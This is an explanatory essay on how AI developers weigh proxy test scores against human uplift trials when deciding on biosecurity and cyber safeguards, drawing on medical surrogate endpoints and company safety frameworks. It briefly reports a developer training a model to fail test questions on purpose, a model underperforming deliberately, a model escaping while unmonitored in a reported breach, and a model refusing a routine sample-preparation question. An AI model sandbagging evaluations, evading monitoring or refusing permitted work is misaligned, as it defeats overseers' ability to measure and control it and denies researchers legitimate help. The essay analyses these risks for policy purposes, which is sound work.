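The hypothetical trial failed every check, and each failure could have hidden a real effect. The developer could correct all of them in one new trial by recruiting several hundred graduates, giving half of them the version of the model that doesn't refuse, starting everyone at the troubleshooting stage and supervising the control group's devices. Until then, the old trial's result is not a good reason to weaken the safeguards.

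If a trial passes all five checks and its interval lies below the margin for material uplift, the developer should believe the trial over the score. That conclusion holds only for the model, people and task in the trial.

The same checks apply when a model scores low but a trial finds clear uplift, though in this case the proxy test is more likely to be wrong than the trial. Refusals may have lowered the score, or the model may have helped people with a step that the questions left out. The developer should act on the uplift while it investigates, unless the trial has a serious flaw.

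### How medicine links a quick measure to an outcome

The five checks can explain a conflict after it has happened. To predict how much uplift a given score implies, a developer also needs to calibrate the proxy test against trials. Medicine has long done this with surrogate measures, which are quick to take and stand in for outcomes that are slow or expensive to observe.

Antibody levels are one example. According to *Correlates of Protection, Thresholds of Protection, and Immunobridging*, regulators in the European Union and the United States approve seasonal flu vaccines based on their effect on the immune system, without large new trials of whether the vaccines prevent illness.

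*Evidence for antibody as a protective correlate for COVID-19 vaccines* (Earle, Ambrosino and colleagues, 2021) compared seven vaccines that had been through large trials to look for a similar link. At first, the reported antibody levels predicted protection poorly, most likely because laboratories had measured them differently. The researchers then divided each vaccine's antibody level by the level the same study reported for people who had recovered from the disease. The correlation with protection rose to 0.79 for antibodies that block the virus and 0.93 for antibodies that bind to it.

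They also used the other six vaccines to predict each vaccine's protection. The true figure fell within the predicted range for five of the seven vaccines when the predictions were based on one type of antibody, and for six when they were based on the other. AI test scores would need a common scale too, since developers use different tools and count refusals differently.

To use antibody levels as a surrogate for a vaccine trial's results, researchers need to know that vaccines which raise antibodies more also protect people more. A correlation between antibody levels and protection among individuals isn't enough to show this. *Immune correlates analysis of the mRNA-1273 COVID-19 vaccine efficacy clinical trial* (Gilbert) found that people with higher antibody levels in a trial of Moderna's vaccine were better protected, but healthier people might produce more antibodies and also resist infection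 better for other reasons.

The same problem would arise in an AI trial. Participants who got more correct answers from a model might also complete more tasks, but perhaps only because able people ask better questions. This correlation wouldn't show that a model with better answers would give more uplift.

Medicine doesn't always meet its own standard. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) reviewed 37 surrogates from assessments of cancer treatments for England's health service. Randomised trials supported eleven, observational studies seven and clinical opinion twelve. The other seven had no supporting evidence. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (2026) reports that, for some US approvals based on weakly tested surrogates, later trials failed to confirm the survival benefit or contradicted it.

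### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio proposes doing for AI what vaccine researchers did with antibodies, and calls the resulting measures "correlates of uplift". The work has three steps:

1. Find where participants in a trial failed, and where the model got them past a difficulty.
2. Turn those points into test items, so that a model has to give the advice that the participants needed.
3. Check across several models whether higher scores on the items go with greater uplift.

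The reanalysis of the laboratory trial's transcripts has begun the first two steps by finding the models' mistakes and checking whether newer models repeat them. The third step is harder because it needs several models of different ability, each with a score and a measured uplift. The trials also have to use similar people, tasks and control groups. Otherwise, a difference in uplift might come from differences between the trials rather than between the models.

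Very little of this data exists. Zhang measured uplift on eight sets of problems, but participants could use several models at once, so the study can't show how much uplift each model gave. The closest data is in Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies, which lists the uplift in Anthropic's trial of plans to acquire a biological weapon as 1.5 times with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 times with Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times with Opus 4.

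Putting the three models in the same order is weak evidence that a proxy test works, because a useless test would do so by chance one time in six. With seven models, as in the vaccine study, the chance would be one in 5,040. The uplift figures are also noisy. The same table gives Sonnet 3.7 an uplift of 2.1 in an earlier trial of the same kind of task.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from several test scores at once:

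uplift ≈ b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + …

Each *b* is a weight estimated from past trials. Developers would apply the formula to each new model, and run human trials as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. But with only two trials, a formula using two scores will nearly always fit the results perfectly, even if neither score is related to uplift.

Drug researchers have the same difficulty. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, a single clinical trial is not enough to validate a surrogate, and several trials must be analysed together. METR adds that many AI test scores appear highly correlated with each other. If so, most tests will seem to track uplift as models improve, and it will be hard to tell which ones measure the help people need.

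*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works through the statistics of approving changes to an AI product from test scores, without an experiment on users. Its example assumes 200 past changes, far more than the number of uplift trials anyone is likely to run. It also shows that random error in measuring both scores and outcomes can make a test that explains 60% of the variation in outcomes appear to explain only 24%.

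Combining unlike trials can produce the opposite error. Schultzberg constructs two groups, with scores and outcomes unrelated within each, yet when he pools them, scores appear to explain 81% of the variation in outcomes. A developer who pooled biology and cyber trials could see the same effect if both scores and uplift were higher in cyber, and might then trust a biology test that doesn't predict uplift.

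Even a well-calibrated test would predict uplift only on the trial's harmless task, and someone would still have to show that this task resembles the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking this by measuring whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on another. Their standard is unclear, because the threshold in the main text is that one task explains more than 25% of the variation in uplift on similar tasks, while the threshold in the appendix is a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

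### How training can break the link

A test score that correlates with uplift can stop doing so once decisions depend on it. If a low score spares a developer from costly safeguards, the developer has a reason to train the model to do badly on the test questions. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's score while its underlying ability kept growing.

Suppose past trials link a score of 40% to an uplift of 1.2, and a score of 60% to an uplift of 2. A new model could score 60%, but its developer has trained it to fail a third of the questions it could answer. It scores 40%, so anyone relying on the link would predict an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2. Training a model to answer similar questions could instead raise its score without making it more useful in a laboratory.

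Private test items make this kind of training harder, and new items from each trial would also help. But someone would have to keep measuring uplift to notice if test scores stopped predicting it. Schultzberg points out that when a company approves changes on scores alone, it stops seeing their outcomes. He recommends running experiments on a random sample of the approved changes.

The equivalent for dangerous capabilities would be to occasionally run an uplift trial on a model chosen at random, whatever its test score. This would also give developers a chance to catch a model that scores low but helps people with dangerous tasks.

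### How trial results age

A trial's result can be out of date before publication. Active Site's laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, almost six months before the paper's date of 18 February 2026. Repeating the trial with a newer model would mean recruiting new participants.

Positive trial results stay informative for longer than null ones. As a reader commented on SecureBio's post, if a model gave people uplift, its more capable successor presumably does too. So the developer doesn't need another trial to justify keeping the safeguards, and can concentrate on whether they work.

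An old null result offers no such assurance, since a stronger model may succeed where the earlier one failed. The result does apply to weaker models, if people use them in the same way. But even the original model may become more useful as people learn to work with it and build tools around it. For reasons like these, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The rule about positive results has exceptions. A model that is better overall may be worse at the step that matters, or so long-winded that it slows people down. Uplift also depends on what else is available. If last year's models are free to download, a new model may add little to what an attacker could already do.

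Comparing each new model only with the one before can hide a growing danger. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees likened this to boiling a frog, because each small change seems harmless next to the last. Suppose each new model raises people's success rate by 30% over its predecessor. No single model comes close to doubling the rate, but after three models people succeed about 2.2 times as often as they did at the start. Developers should therefore also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

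### Trials every six months

Luca Righetti of METR proposes that developers continue to run proxy tests on every new model, while researchers run in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, and more often over time, to check whether the proxy tests are still accurate. He suggests that if decisions required constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, recruiting new participants as new models came out.

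Righetti's proposal requires release decisions to be reversible to a meaningful degree. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and a later trial finds unexpected uplift, it can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. He says the proposal fails when a developer can't withdraw a release, when the stakes between trials are too high or when the next trial is too far away.

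Six months is a long gap between trials. Four frontier models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial, and at that rate about 13 would come out in six months. The schedule would also be hard to keep, because the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, although Righetti thinks later ones could be quicker. SecureBio expects that researchers might manage one a year.

Twice-yearly trials would still be slow to produce a correlate of uplift. Earle and colleagues' study covered seven vaccines, and testing seven models one per trial would take three years from the first trial to the last. If each trial tested three models, the total would reach nine by the third trial, one year after the first.

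But each model would need its own group of participants. If everyone can use every model, as in the laboratory trial, nobody can tell how much each one helped. Testing three models against a control group, with 75 people in each group, would require 300 people, about twice as many as the laboratory trial had.

Models that anyone can download fail Righetti's condition, so their developers would have to run the trial before release.

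## Weighing conflicting results: probabilities and the cost of each error

When a model scores high on a proxy test but the uplift trial is inconclusive, its developer often has to decide about safeguards before anyone can run a better trial. The developer can use both results to estimate how likely material uplift is, then compare the expected harm with the downsides of the safeguards.

### How far each result should move an estimate

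The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result counts for or against uplift. It is the probability of the result if the model gives material uplift, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. A ratio above 1 makes uplift more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The odds of uplift after a study equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio (Pauker, 2005, *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*).

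Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer initially estimates a 20% chance that its model provides material uplift, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A model that provides uplift has a 95% chance of scoring high on the proxy test, and a model that doesn't has a 60% chance. A high score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or 1.58. It raises the odds to 0.40, which is a probability of 28%. The increase is small because models that don't provide uplift often score high too.

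A trial then finds no significant effect. With 36% power, the trial would miss real uplift 64% of the time. If the model makes no difference, the trial would find no significant effect 95% of the time, since a 5% significance level allows 5% false alarms. Dividing 0.64 by 0.95 gives a ratio of 0.67, which brings the probability back down to 21%. A trial with 90% power would miss real uplift only 10% of the time, so the same null result would lower the probability to 4%.

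| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the latest result | Probability of material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 20% |
| High score | 1.58 | 28% |
| High score, then null trial with 36% power | 0.67 | 21% |
| High score, then null trial with 90% power | 0.11 | 4% |
| Low score, no trial | 0.125 | 3% |

The high score and the weak trial's null result almost cancel out, so the developer's estimate of the probability that uplift is real barely changes. The low score in the bottom row has a 5% chance of occurring if uplift is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. In this example, a low score on a cheap test is far more reassuring than a null result from a weak trial, if the testers got the model's best performance.

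The laboratory trial of novices also had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, but calling its result "not significant" leaves out much of the evidence. There were nine successes, four with AI and five without. Given that total, this split is about 0.42 times as likely if AI doubles the odds as if it has no effect. Using 0.42 instead of 0.67 would lower the probability to 14%. The results for intermediate steps point the other way, since Hong and colleagues estimated that AI probably helped people progress on every task.

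### When the results are not independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the test and trial results are independent, given whether the model gives uplift. For example, among models that do give uplift, those with high test scores must be no more likely than the rest to show it in a trial.

If this assumption fails, a developer can count the same evidence twice. Suppose it runs five proxy tests instead of one, and the model scores high on all of them. Multiplying five ratios of 1.58 would raise the probability from 20% to 71%. But METR points out that many biology test scores appear highly correlated. If all five tests measure the same general ability, the other four add nothing to the first, and the probability is still 28%.

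Double counting can also make a model look too safe. After a low score and a null trial with 90% power, multiplication gives a probability of 0.3%. If the model's refusals caused both results, the trial adds no evidence and the probability stays at 3%.

The developer can avoid this error by estimating how likely a null trial is for a model that gives uplift but has already scored low on the question-based test. If refusals explain the low score, that probability may be close to 100% instead of 10%.

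### When safeguards are worth their cost

Doctors also have to act on uncertain evidence, and *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. They may treat a patient for malaria even when the disease is not very likely, because it can kill and needs quick action. They want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy, because it is very toxic.

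The equivalent rule for an AI developer is to apply safeguards when:

probability of material uplift × avoidable loss > cost of safeguards

The avoidable loss is the harm the safeguards would prevent if the uplift is real. The safeguards' downsides include the engineering work they require and the legitimate research they block.

Two trials can both find "no significant effect" and still support opposite decisions. If the avoidable loss is 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should apply them when the probability is above 5%. The probability is 21% after the weak null trial, which justifies the safeguards, but only 4% after the strong one, so the developer can do without them.

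*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the medical version of this rule. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. In the AI example, B is 19 (the loss of 20 avoided, minus the 1 lost by acting) and H is 1, so the threshold is again 5%.

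The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Cutoff | After the weak null trial | After the strong null trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 21%: apply safeguards | 4%: no safeguards |
| Prior chance of 5% | 5% | 5.3%: apply safeguards | 0.9%: no safeguards |
| Prior chance of 50% | 5% | 52%: apply safeguards | 14%: apply safeguards |
| Avoidable loss 4 times the cost | 25% | 21%: no safeguards | 4%: no safeguards |
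| Avoidable loss 100 times the cost | 1% | 21%: apply safeguards | 4%: apply safeguards |
| Safeguards half as effective | 10% | 21%: apply safeguards | 4%: no safeguards |

Halving the safeguards' effectiveness changes neither decision. But if the safeguards were so easy to bypass that they prevented only a tenth as much harm, the cutoff would be 50%, and the developer would not apply them even after the high score. The model could still be dangerous, so the developer would need better safeguards or should consider withholding the model.

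The size of the loss is probably the hardest of these inputs to estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates it for attacks by individuals or very small groups. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion.

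If safeguards prevented half of that $100 billion loss, they would be worth up to $2 billion a year even at a 4% probability. A ratio of 20 may therefore be much too low for biology. But Righetti's scenario assumes more help than a doubling of novices' success in a laboratory, so a developer shouldn't use $100 billion as the loss for every case of material uplift.

His range is also wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year with AI. A developer still has to count an uncertain loss, because the rule uses the average over all the possibilities. If the loss is equally likely to be 2 or 38 times the cost, the average is 20 and the cutoff is still 5%.

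Experts are fairly optimistic about safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but only to 0.4% if countermeasures were also in place, so the countermeasures would remove about 89% of the increase. They include legally required screening of DNA orders, so a developer can't credit the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

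More formal methods still depend on judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts give a best guess and a range for each step of a threat model at several levels of AI capability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls its uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but defends it as generally more helpful than no model. Writing the numbers down at least lets a critic change one and see whether the decision changes.

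### Which evidence should carry the most weight

Vaccaro and colleagues want harmful uplift to be a core measure of AI safety, and want regulators to require a review when it passes a set level. The decision rule supports their proposal because it depends on uplift. They also point out that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general ability. If nearly every strong new model scores high, a developer learns little from a high score. In the example, if 90% of models without uplift had scored high, a high score would have raised the probability of uplift only from 20% to 21%.

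But a human trial is not automatically better evidence. The weak null trial changed the estimate about as little as the high score did. Making trials the core measure would help only if the trials were large enough, and many developers would still have to decide before the results came in. Vaccaro and colleagues partly accept this, since they would use benchmark scores to predict uplift between trials.

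SecureBio would rely on proxy tests for routine monitoring and use a few good trials as reference points. It argues that critics rarely account for the downsides of waiting for better evidence.

Monitoring requires likelihood ratios, but nobody has run enough trials to estimate them well. The 0.95 and 0.60 in the example are guesses, and a developer's real figures would be little better. For now, proxy tests are better for detecting that a new model is much more capable than the last model tested in a trial than for measuring how much uplift it gives.

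### Who should bear the burden of proof

Some people argue that uncertainty alone should trigger safeguards when the harm could be catastrophic. SecureBio compares biosecurity with drug approval, where missing a danger does limited harm, and concludes that biosecurity decisions will have to rest on less certainty. Safeguards also take months to build, and METR adds that using them before they are essential lets a developer find their weaknesses and make them block fewer harmless questions.

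But no test can bring the probability of uplift to zero. If any uncertainty were enough to require safeguards, a developer could never remove one, and would have little reason to pay for a trial that might clear the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A cutoff avoids this by setting in advance how much uncertainty is acceptable. METR's advice also concerns building safeguards early, which doesn't affect legitimate users until the developer switches them on.

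Others think that weak evidence should not justify restricting legitimate science. As of late 2024, every study with an internet control group had found no significant increase in risk, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, add that the models that raise concern also speed up work on vaccines, diagnostics and the detection of new pathogens. Indiscriminate restrictions can therefore also cause deaths and weaken defences against the attacks they are meant to prevent.

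The cost of safeguards should include these losses. If they doubled the cost in the example, the cutoff would rise from 5% to 10%, and the weak null trial would still not be enough to clear the model. Requiring proof that uplift is more likely than not would set the cutoff at 50%, which makes sense only if the avoidable loss is less than twice the cost of safeguards. Pauker rejects that standard for serious diseases with fairly safe treatments, where a probability of disease well below 50% may justify treatment. The early null results were also weak evidence of safety, and later trials found uplift on computer tasks.

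Narrower safeguards would satisfy both sides better than a higher standard of proof. Anthropic started with broad safeguards on Fable 5 to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months, then narrowed them. It also runs a verification programme that gives life scientists less restrictive access to some models. These measures reduce the harm from a false alarm without removing protection against a real danger.

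The availability of other models also matters. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a routine question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. All four leading open models answered it. A molecular biologist graded two of their answers at 85%, above the 75% for the older Claude Opus 5.

If attackers could get most of the same help from open models, safeguards on one company's model would prevent less harm. If this reduced the avoidable loss from 20 times the cost of the safeguards to 5 times, the cutoff would be 20%, and the 21% probability remaining after the weak trial would only just justify them. But one harmless question, graded by one person, can't show that open models are as good at dangerous tasks.

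### When another trial is worth running

A trial is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies the same principle to medical tests, and *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains the two cutoffs that doctors therefore use. They neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below the lower cutoff, test when it is between the two, and treat without testing when it is above the upper one.

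In the example, the developer's probability estimate is 21% after the high score and the weak trial. Another null trial with 36% power would lower it only to 15%, still far above the 5% cutoff. A positive result would also lead to safeguards, so a second weak trial could not change the decision. Starting from 21%, it would take five independent null results of this kind to get below the cutoff.

A trial with 90% power could change the decision. It has a 77% chance of a null result, which would reduce the probability to 2.7%. Dropping the safeguards would then save their full cost but leave an expected loss of about 55% of that cost (0.027 × 20). The net saving would be 45% of the cost, or 35% after multiplying by the 77% chance of a null result. If the safeguards cost $10 million over the model's life, the trial would be worth up to $3.5 million.

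Delay reduces the trial's value. If the result arrives halfway through the model's life, the developer can save only half as much, so the trial is worth at most $1.75 million. That is less than the $1.9 million that the laboratory trial cost, and a trial with 90% power would probably cost more. A trial may still pay for itself if the result also applies to later models.

The cutoff also depends on the stakes. If the avoidable loss is 100 times the cost, the cutoff is 1%, and even the strong trial could not bring the probability below that. The developer would do better to spend the money for the trial on improving the safeguards.

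The strong trial would be worth more after a low proxy score than after the conflicting results. At 3%, the developer would release the model without safeguards, so the trial's value comes from the chance of catching a danger that the proxy test missed. By the same method, this value is about 47% of the safeguards' cost.

A trial can also help people agree. Before learning the laboratory trial's result, the middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk of a large outbreak anywhere from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Their estimates were much closer together afterwards. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may explain only part of the change.

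### When a release cannot be undone

A developer can add safeguards to a hosted model later, but Chan and colleagues write that once it publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce any safeguard that depends on its control of the model. Waiting to publish therefore preserves the option of adding such safeguards.

Extending the example shows how much this choice can be worth. Suppose the probability of uplift is 4%, the model will matter for five years, and another trial with 90% power will produce results after six months. The loss from restricting the model for all five years is 1 unit, and the loss from missing real uplift for all five years is 20. Both losses accumulate evenly over time. Restricting a hosted model means applying safeguards, and restricting a downloadable one means withholding its weights.

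| Choice | Expected cost, excluding the trial |
|---|---|
| Restrict the model for five years | 1.00 |
| Hosted model: release now, add safeguards if the trial finds uplift | 0.23 |
| Downloadable model: publish the weights now | 0.80 |
| Downloadable model: wait for the trial, publish if it finds no uplift | 0.25 |

At a 4% probability, releasing the hosted model immediately is justified, and publishing the weights now is better than withholding them for five years. But waiting six months for the trial carries less than a third of the expected loss of publishing now. With these numbers, publishing the weights immediately is the best choice only if the probability is below about 0.8%.

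The case for waiting depends on learning something during the delay. If nobody runs another trial, waiting six months only postpones the decision. The case is also weaker if equally capable weights are already available, because withholding one more set would prevent little harm. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether an openly released biology model adds much to what an attacker could get from published sequences and search tools.

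## How developers and regulators decide when the evidence is mixed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe dangerous abilities in words, collect test results and expert opinions, and leave senior staff to judge whether a model fits the description. None of them has published a probability of uplift above which it applies safeguards. When the results conflict, the outcome therefore depends heavily on how the company worded its threshold and on whether it has to prove that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

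### Three sets of thresholds

The table compares the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower threshold | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known catastrophic weapon and use it | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
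| Biology, higher threshold | Can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team needs to develop a novel weapon | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without a human | None |
| Cyber | None | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a human | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
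| Persuasion | None | None since April 2025 | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm |

The lower biology thresholds all concern uplift, but none quantifies it. If a trial found that a model doubled novices' success rate, people could still disagree about whether the model "significantly" helps.

The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

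Suppose 4% of people complete a task with the tools of 2021, 8% with the best AI of 2023 and 12% with a new model. The success rate with the new model is three times the rate with the 2021 tools, but only one and a half times the rate with the 2023 AI. A trial whose control group has no AI is close to OpenAI's comparison, which starts from 2021. Anthropic's comparison starts from 2023, so the control group would need a model from that year, and a trial without one would overstate the uplift.

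Both starting points stay fixed as models improve, so each new model isn't compared only with its predecessor. But the starting points get harder to reproduce every year, because a control group can no longer use the internet as it was in 2021.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons, which affects what a trial would need to show. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Since May 2026, a model has had to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to meet the threshold. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, expertise held by a few hundred specialists worldwide, and a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

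A developer could measure substantial uplift by comparing teams that have the model with teams that don't. To test whether the model can replace a specialist, the developer would also need teams that have a specialist but no model. The model would cross the threshold if the teams using it did about as well as the teams with a specialist. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

### Cyber and persuasion

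Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview partly because of the model's hacking ability, but its policy has no threshold for cyber capabilities. The policy therefore did not require the restriction, and it doesn't specify what evidence would justify lifting such a restriction. Anthropic says it keeps the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and handles other concerns elsewhere, such as in its usage rules.

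OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger from 2023 until April 2025, when it limited its framework to harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It also required that a danger be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria but did not specify which ones it failed.

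Persuasion clearly meets the requirement that a danger be measurable, since an experiment with 2,000 people can cost less than $5,000. The case for dropping it is stronger on severity and speed, because a campaign usually shifts opinion gradually, and in experiments much of the shift fades within months.

OpenAI now relies on rules against political campaigning and on investigations of influence operations. These can catch misuse, but they don't require the company to measure how persuasive a model is before release. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

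### What counts as evidence, and who has to prove what

OpenAI uses the two kinds of evidence one after the other. Every model covered by the framework first goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated proxy tests with warning scores set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can then ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert opinions or a laboratory study.

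If the model scores below the warning levels, the group may conclude that it has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. If it scores above them, the group can declare the threshold crossed or ask for a deep dive. A human trial is therefore optional and most likely to follow a high score, which leaves low scores unchecked.

OpenAI describes deep dives as a way to validate the proxy tests, but it has no rule for a deep dive that contradicts them and relies on "holistic judgment" instead. It does start work on safeguards before a formal decision if a model appears likely to cross a threshold. It can also use a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability if it suspects the model is underperforming on purpose.

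Anthropic's approach to uncertain evidence has changed more. Its 2023 policy relied on tests chosen in advance, with a safety buffer that required a model to stay well short of the capability threshold. In October 2024 the company dropped the fixed tests and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It said fixed tests might miss new dangers or give warnings too early.

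The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in May 2025 allowed the company to keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe, and an inconclusive trial counted against releasing it with ordinary safeguards.

The 2026 policy has no equally explicit rule. Such a rule is hardly necessary for known weapons, because Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve its stronger safeguards. For novel weapons, the company recommends that every developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not commit to following that recommendation if its competitors don't.

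Google DeepMind allows for uncertainty in its tests by setting an early-warning alert below each capability threshold. When a model reaches the alert level, DeepMind starts a response plan. This gives the company time to prepare safeguards, but the alert is useful only if the tests measure the right ability.

All three companies make the final decision internally. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with oversight from a board committee. Google DeepMind relies on safety and compliance councils.

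Outsiders can't always tell who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Decisions in 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic switched on its stronger biology safeguards. According to the system card, its proxy results showed more biology knowledge and better tool use than earlier models, but uneven knowledge of weapons. In Anthropic's small planning trial, its uplift was just under the highest level the company considered acceptable.

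Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out. It therefore based its decision on the rule about being "sufficiently far away", and much of its doubt came from the trial. Anthropic kept ordinary safeguards for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which gave less uplift in the same trial, although the groups were so small that much of the difference in uplift could be due to chance.

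Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and described the rating as a precaution. It published no new human trial to support the decision and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement, although the threshold concerns how much a model helps novices.

Google DeepMind used its alerts in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early warning for cyber capabilities in 2025, and the company sped up its work on safeguards because a later version might cross the threshold. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

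Google DeepMind had large human experiments that found an effect on manipulation, yet it placed Gemini 3 Pro below its manipulation threshold in November 2025. The two are consistent because the threshold requires severe harm, while the experiments measured choices in short conversations. A statistically significant result can therefore leave it largely unsettled whether a model meets a threshold for much greater effects than the experiment measured.

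### Decisions in 2026

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and that it paused some work on the model. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold, the first of its models to be placed at that level.

This threshold concerns what a model can do without human guidance, so tests of the model alone were the right kind of evidence. Doubt was enough to slow the work, and further tests led to the formal rating.

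The case also tested what OpenAI does once a model reaches Critical, the highest level. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for such models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, two weeks before it rated Astra Critical.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen when a developer underestimates a model. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models.

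The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing these models need, or about $40 million on a training run that would otherwise use $200 million of computing. Such a figure is an input to the expected-cost rule, but few developers publish one.

Anthropic offers one model in two forms, the generally available Fable and the restricted Mythos, which makes the decision less of a choice between release and restriction. Its policy had allowed different safeguards for different users since October 2024. For general access, the policy still required testers to try intensively to break the safeguards, but for trusted users it allowed access controls and monitoring instead.

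Offering approved customers a less restricted version of the model reduces the harm from a false alarm, because a vaccine laboratory can apply for it. But it also makes safety depend more on choosing the right customers. Chan and colleagues note that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards built into the model less effective. A trial with novices can't measure that risk, because the person misusing the model may be a trained scientist with a legitimate employer.

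The next table summarises the main decisions.

| Model and danger | Proxy tests | Human trial | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, known weapons | Mixed | 2.53 times the control score | Stronger safeguards, because Anthropic could not rule out the danger |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Strong enough to cause concern | No new trial published | High, as a precaution |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, weapons | Reached the early-warning alert | None published | More safeguards, without a finding that it had crossed the threshold |
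| Gemini 3 Pro, manipulation | Used manipulative tactics, especially when told to | Clear effects on some topics | Below the threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber | Very strong | None needed for this threshold | Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, novel weapons | Strong on some tests | Expert exercises without a control group | Below the threshold, mainly on expert judgement |

Only the Opus 4 decision relied heavily on a controlled trial of uplift. In the other cases, there was no trial, the trial measured something too far from the threshold, or a trial would have been the wrong test.

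Amazon gave its trial a larger role. Gupta and colleagues distinguish preliminary warnings from findings confirmed under criteria they set in advance. For example, an expert-level answer could prompt a closer look but could not by itself confirm material uplift. Their findings informed Amazon's safeguards. This procedure is clearer than an open-ended judgement, though the team's radiological finding was hard to reconcile with its own rule.

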